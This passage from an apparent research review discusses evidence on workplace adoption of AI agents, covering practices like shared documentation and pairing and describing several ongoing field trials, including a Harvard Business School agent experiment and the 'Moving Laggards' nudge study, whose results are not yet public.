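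There is less evidence on shared instructions and time to learn. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends documenting how a project works and pairing junior developers with senior ones when they use agents. The advice is sensible because planning was associated with better results in Sarkar's data, but Sarkar did not test either practice. OpenAI's departments took up Codex within months of being trained and pressured to use it, but the agent was improving at the same time, which may also explain the uptake.

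### Trials without results yet

A Harvard Business School trial should give better evidence on how to set up agents at work. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) describes an experiment planned for February 2026 with about 2,000 employees at a large company. The experiment compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent, and standard Copilot. The main outcome is work quality, and the researchers will also look at time and delegation. The results do not appear to be public yet.

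If the locally built agents do best, missing context is probably a large part of the problem, and shared instructions could help. If standard Copilot does just as well, employers may gain little from building their own agents. But all participants get training and do tasks set for the experiment, so the trial can't measure how much they would delegate in their ordinary jobs.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (2026) may come closer to that. In this experiment, which runs until July 2027, employees of a large consulting firm can create and train their own agents. Another trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, finished in August 2026 and could show which skills still matter when AI writes code. It gave employees of an Indian IT company no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI, and graded their programs with tests they couldn't see.

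The most direct test of the adoption gap is *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), a trial registered in May. It uses nudges and training to encourage AI use at work, and looks separately at employees who have access to AI but don't use it routinely. It will measure whether people start using AI, whether they continue, and how well they use it. If a nudge alone produces lasting use, habit was probably the main obstacle. If people need training, they probably lacked skill. If they try AI after either one and then stop, they may have found it wasn't worth their time.
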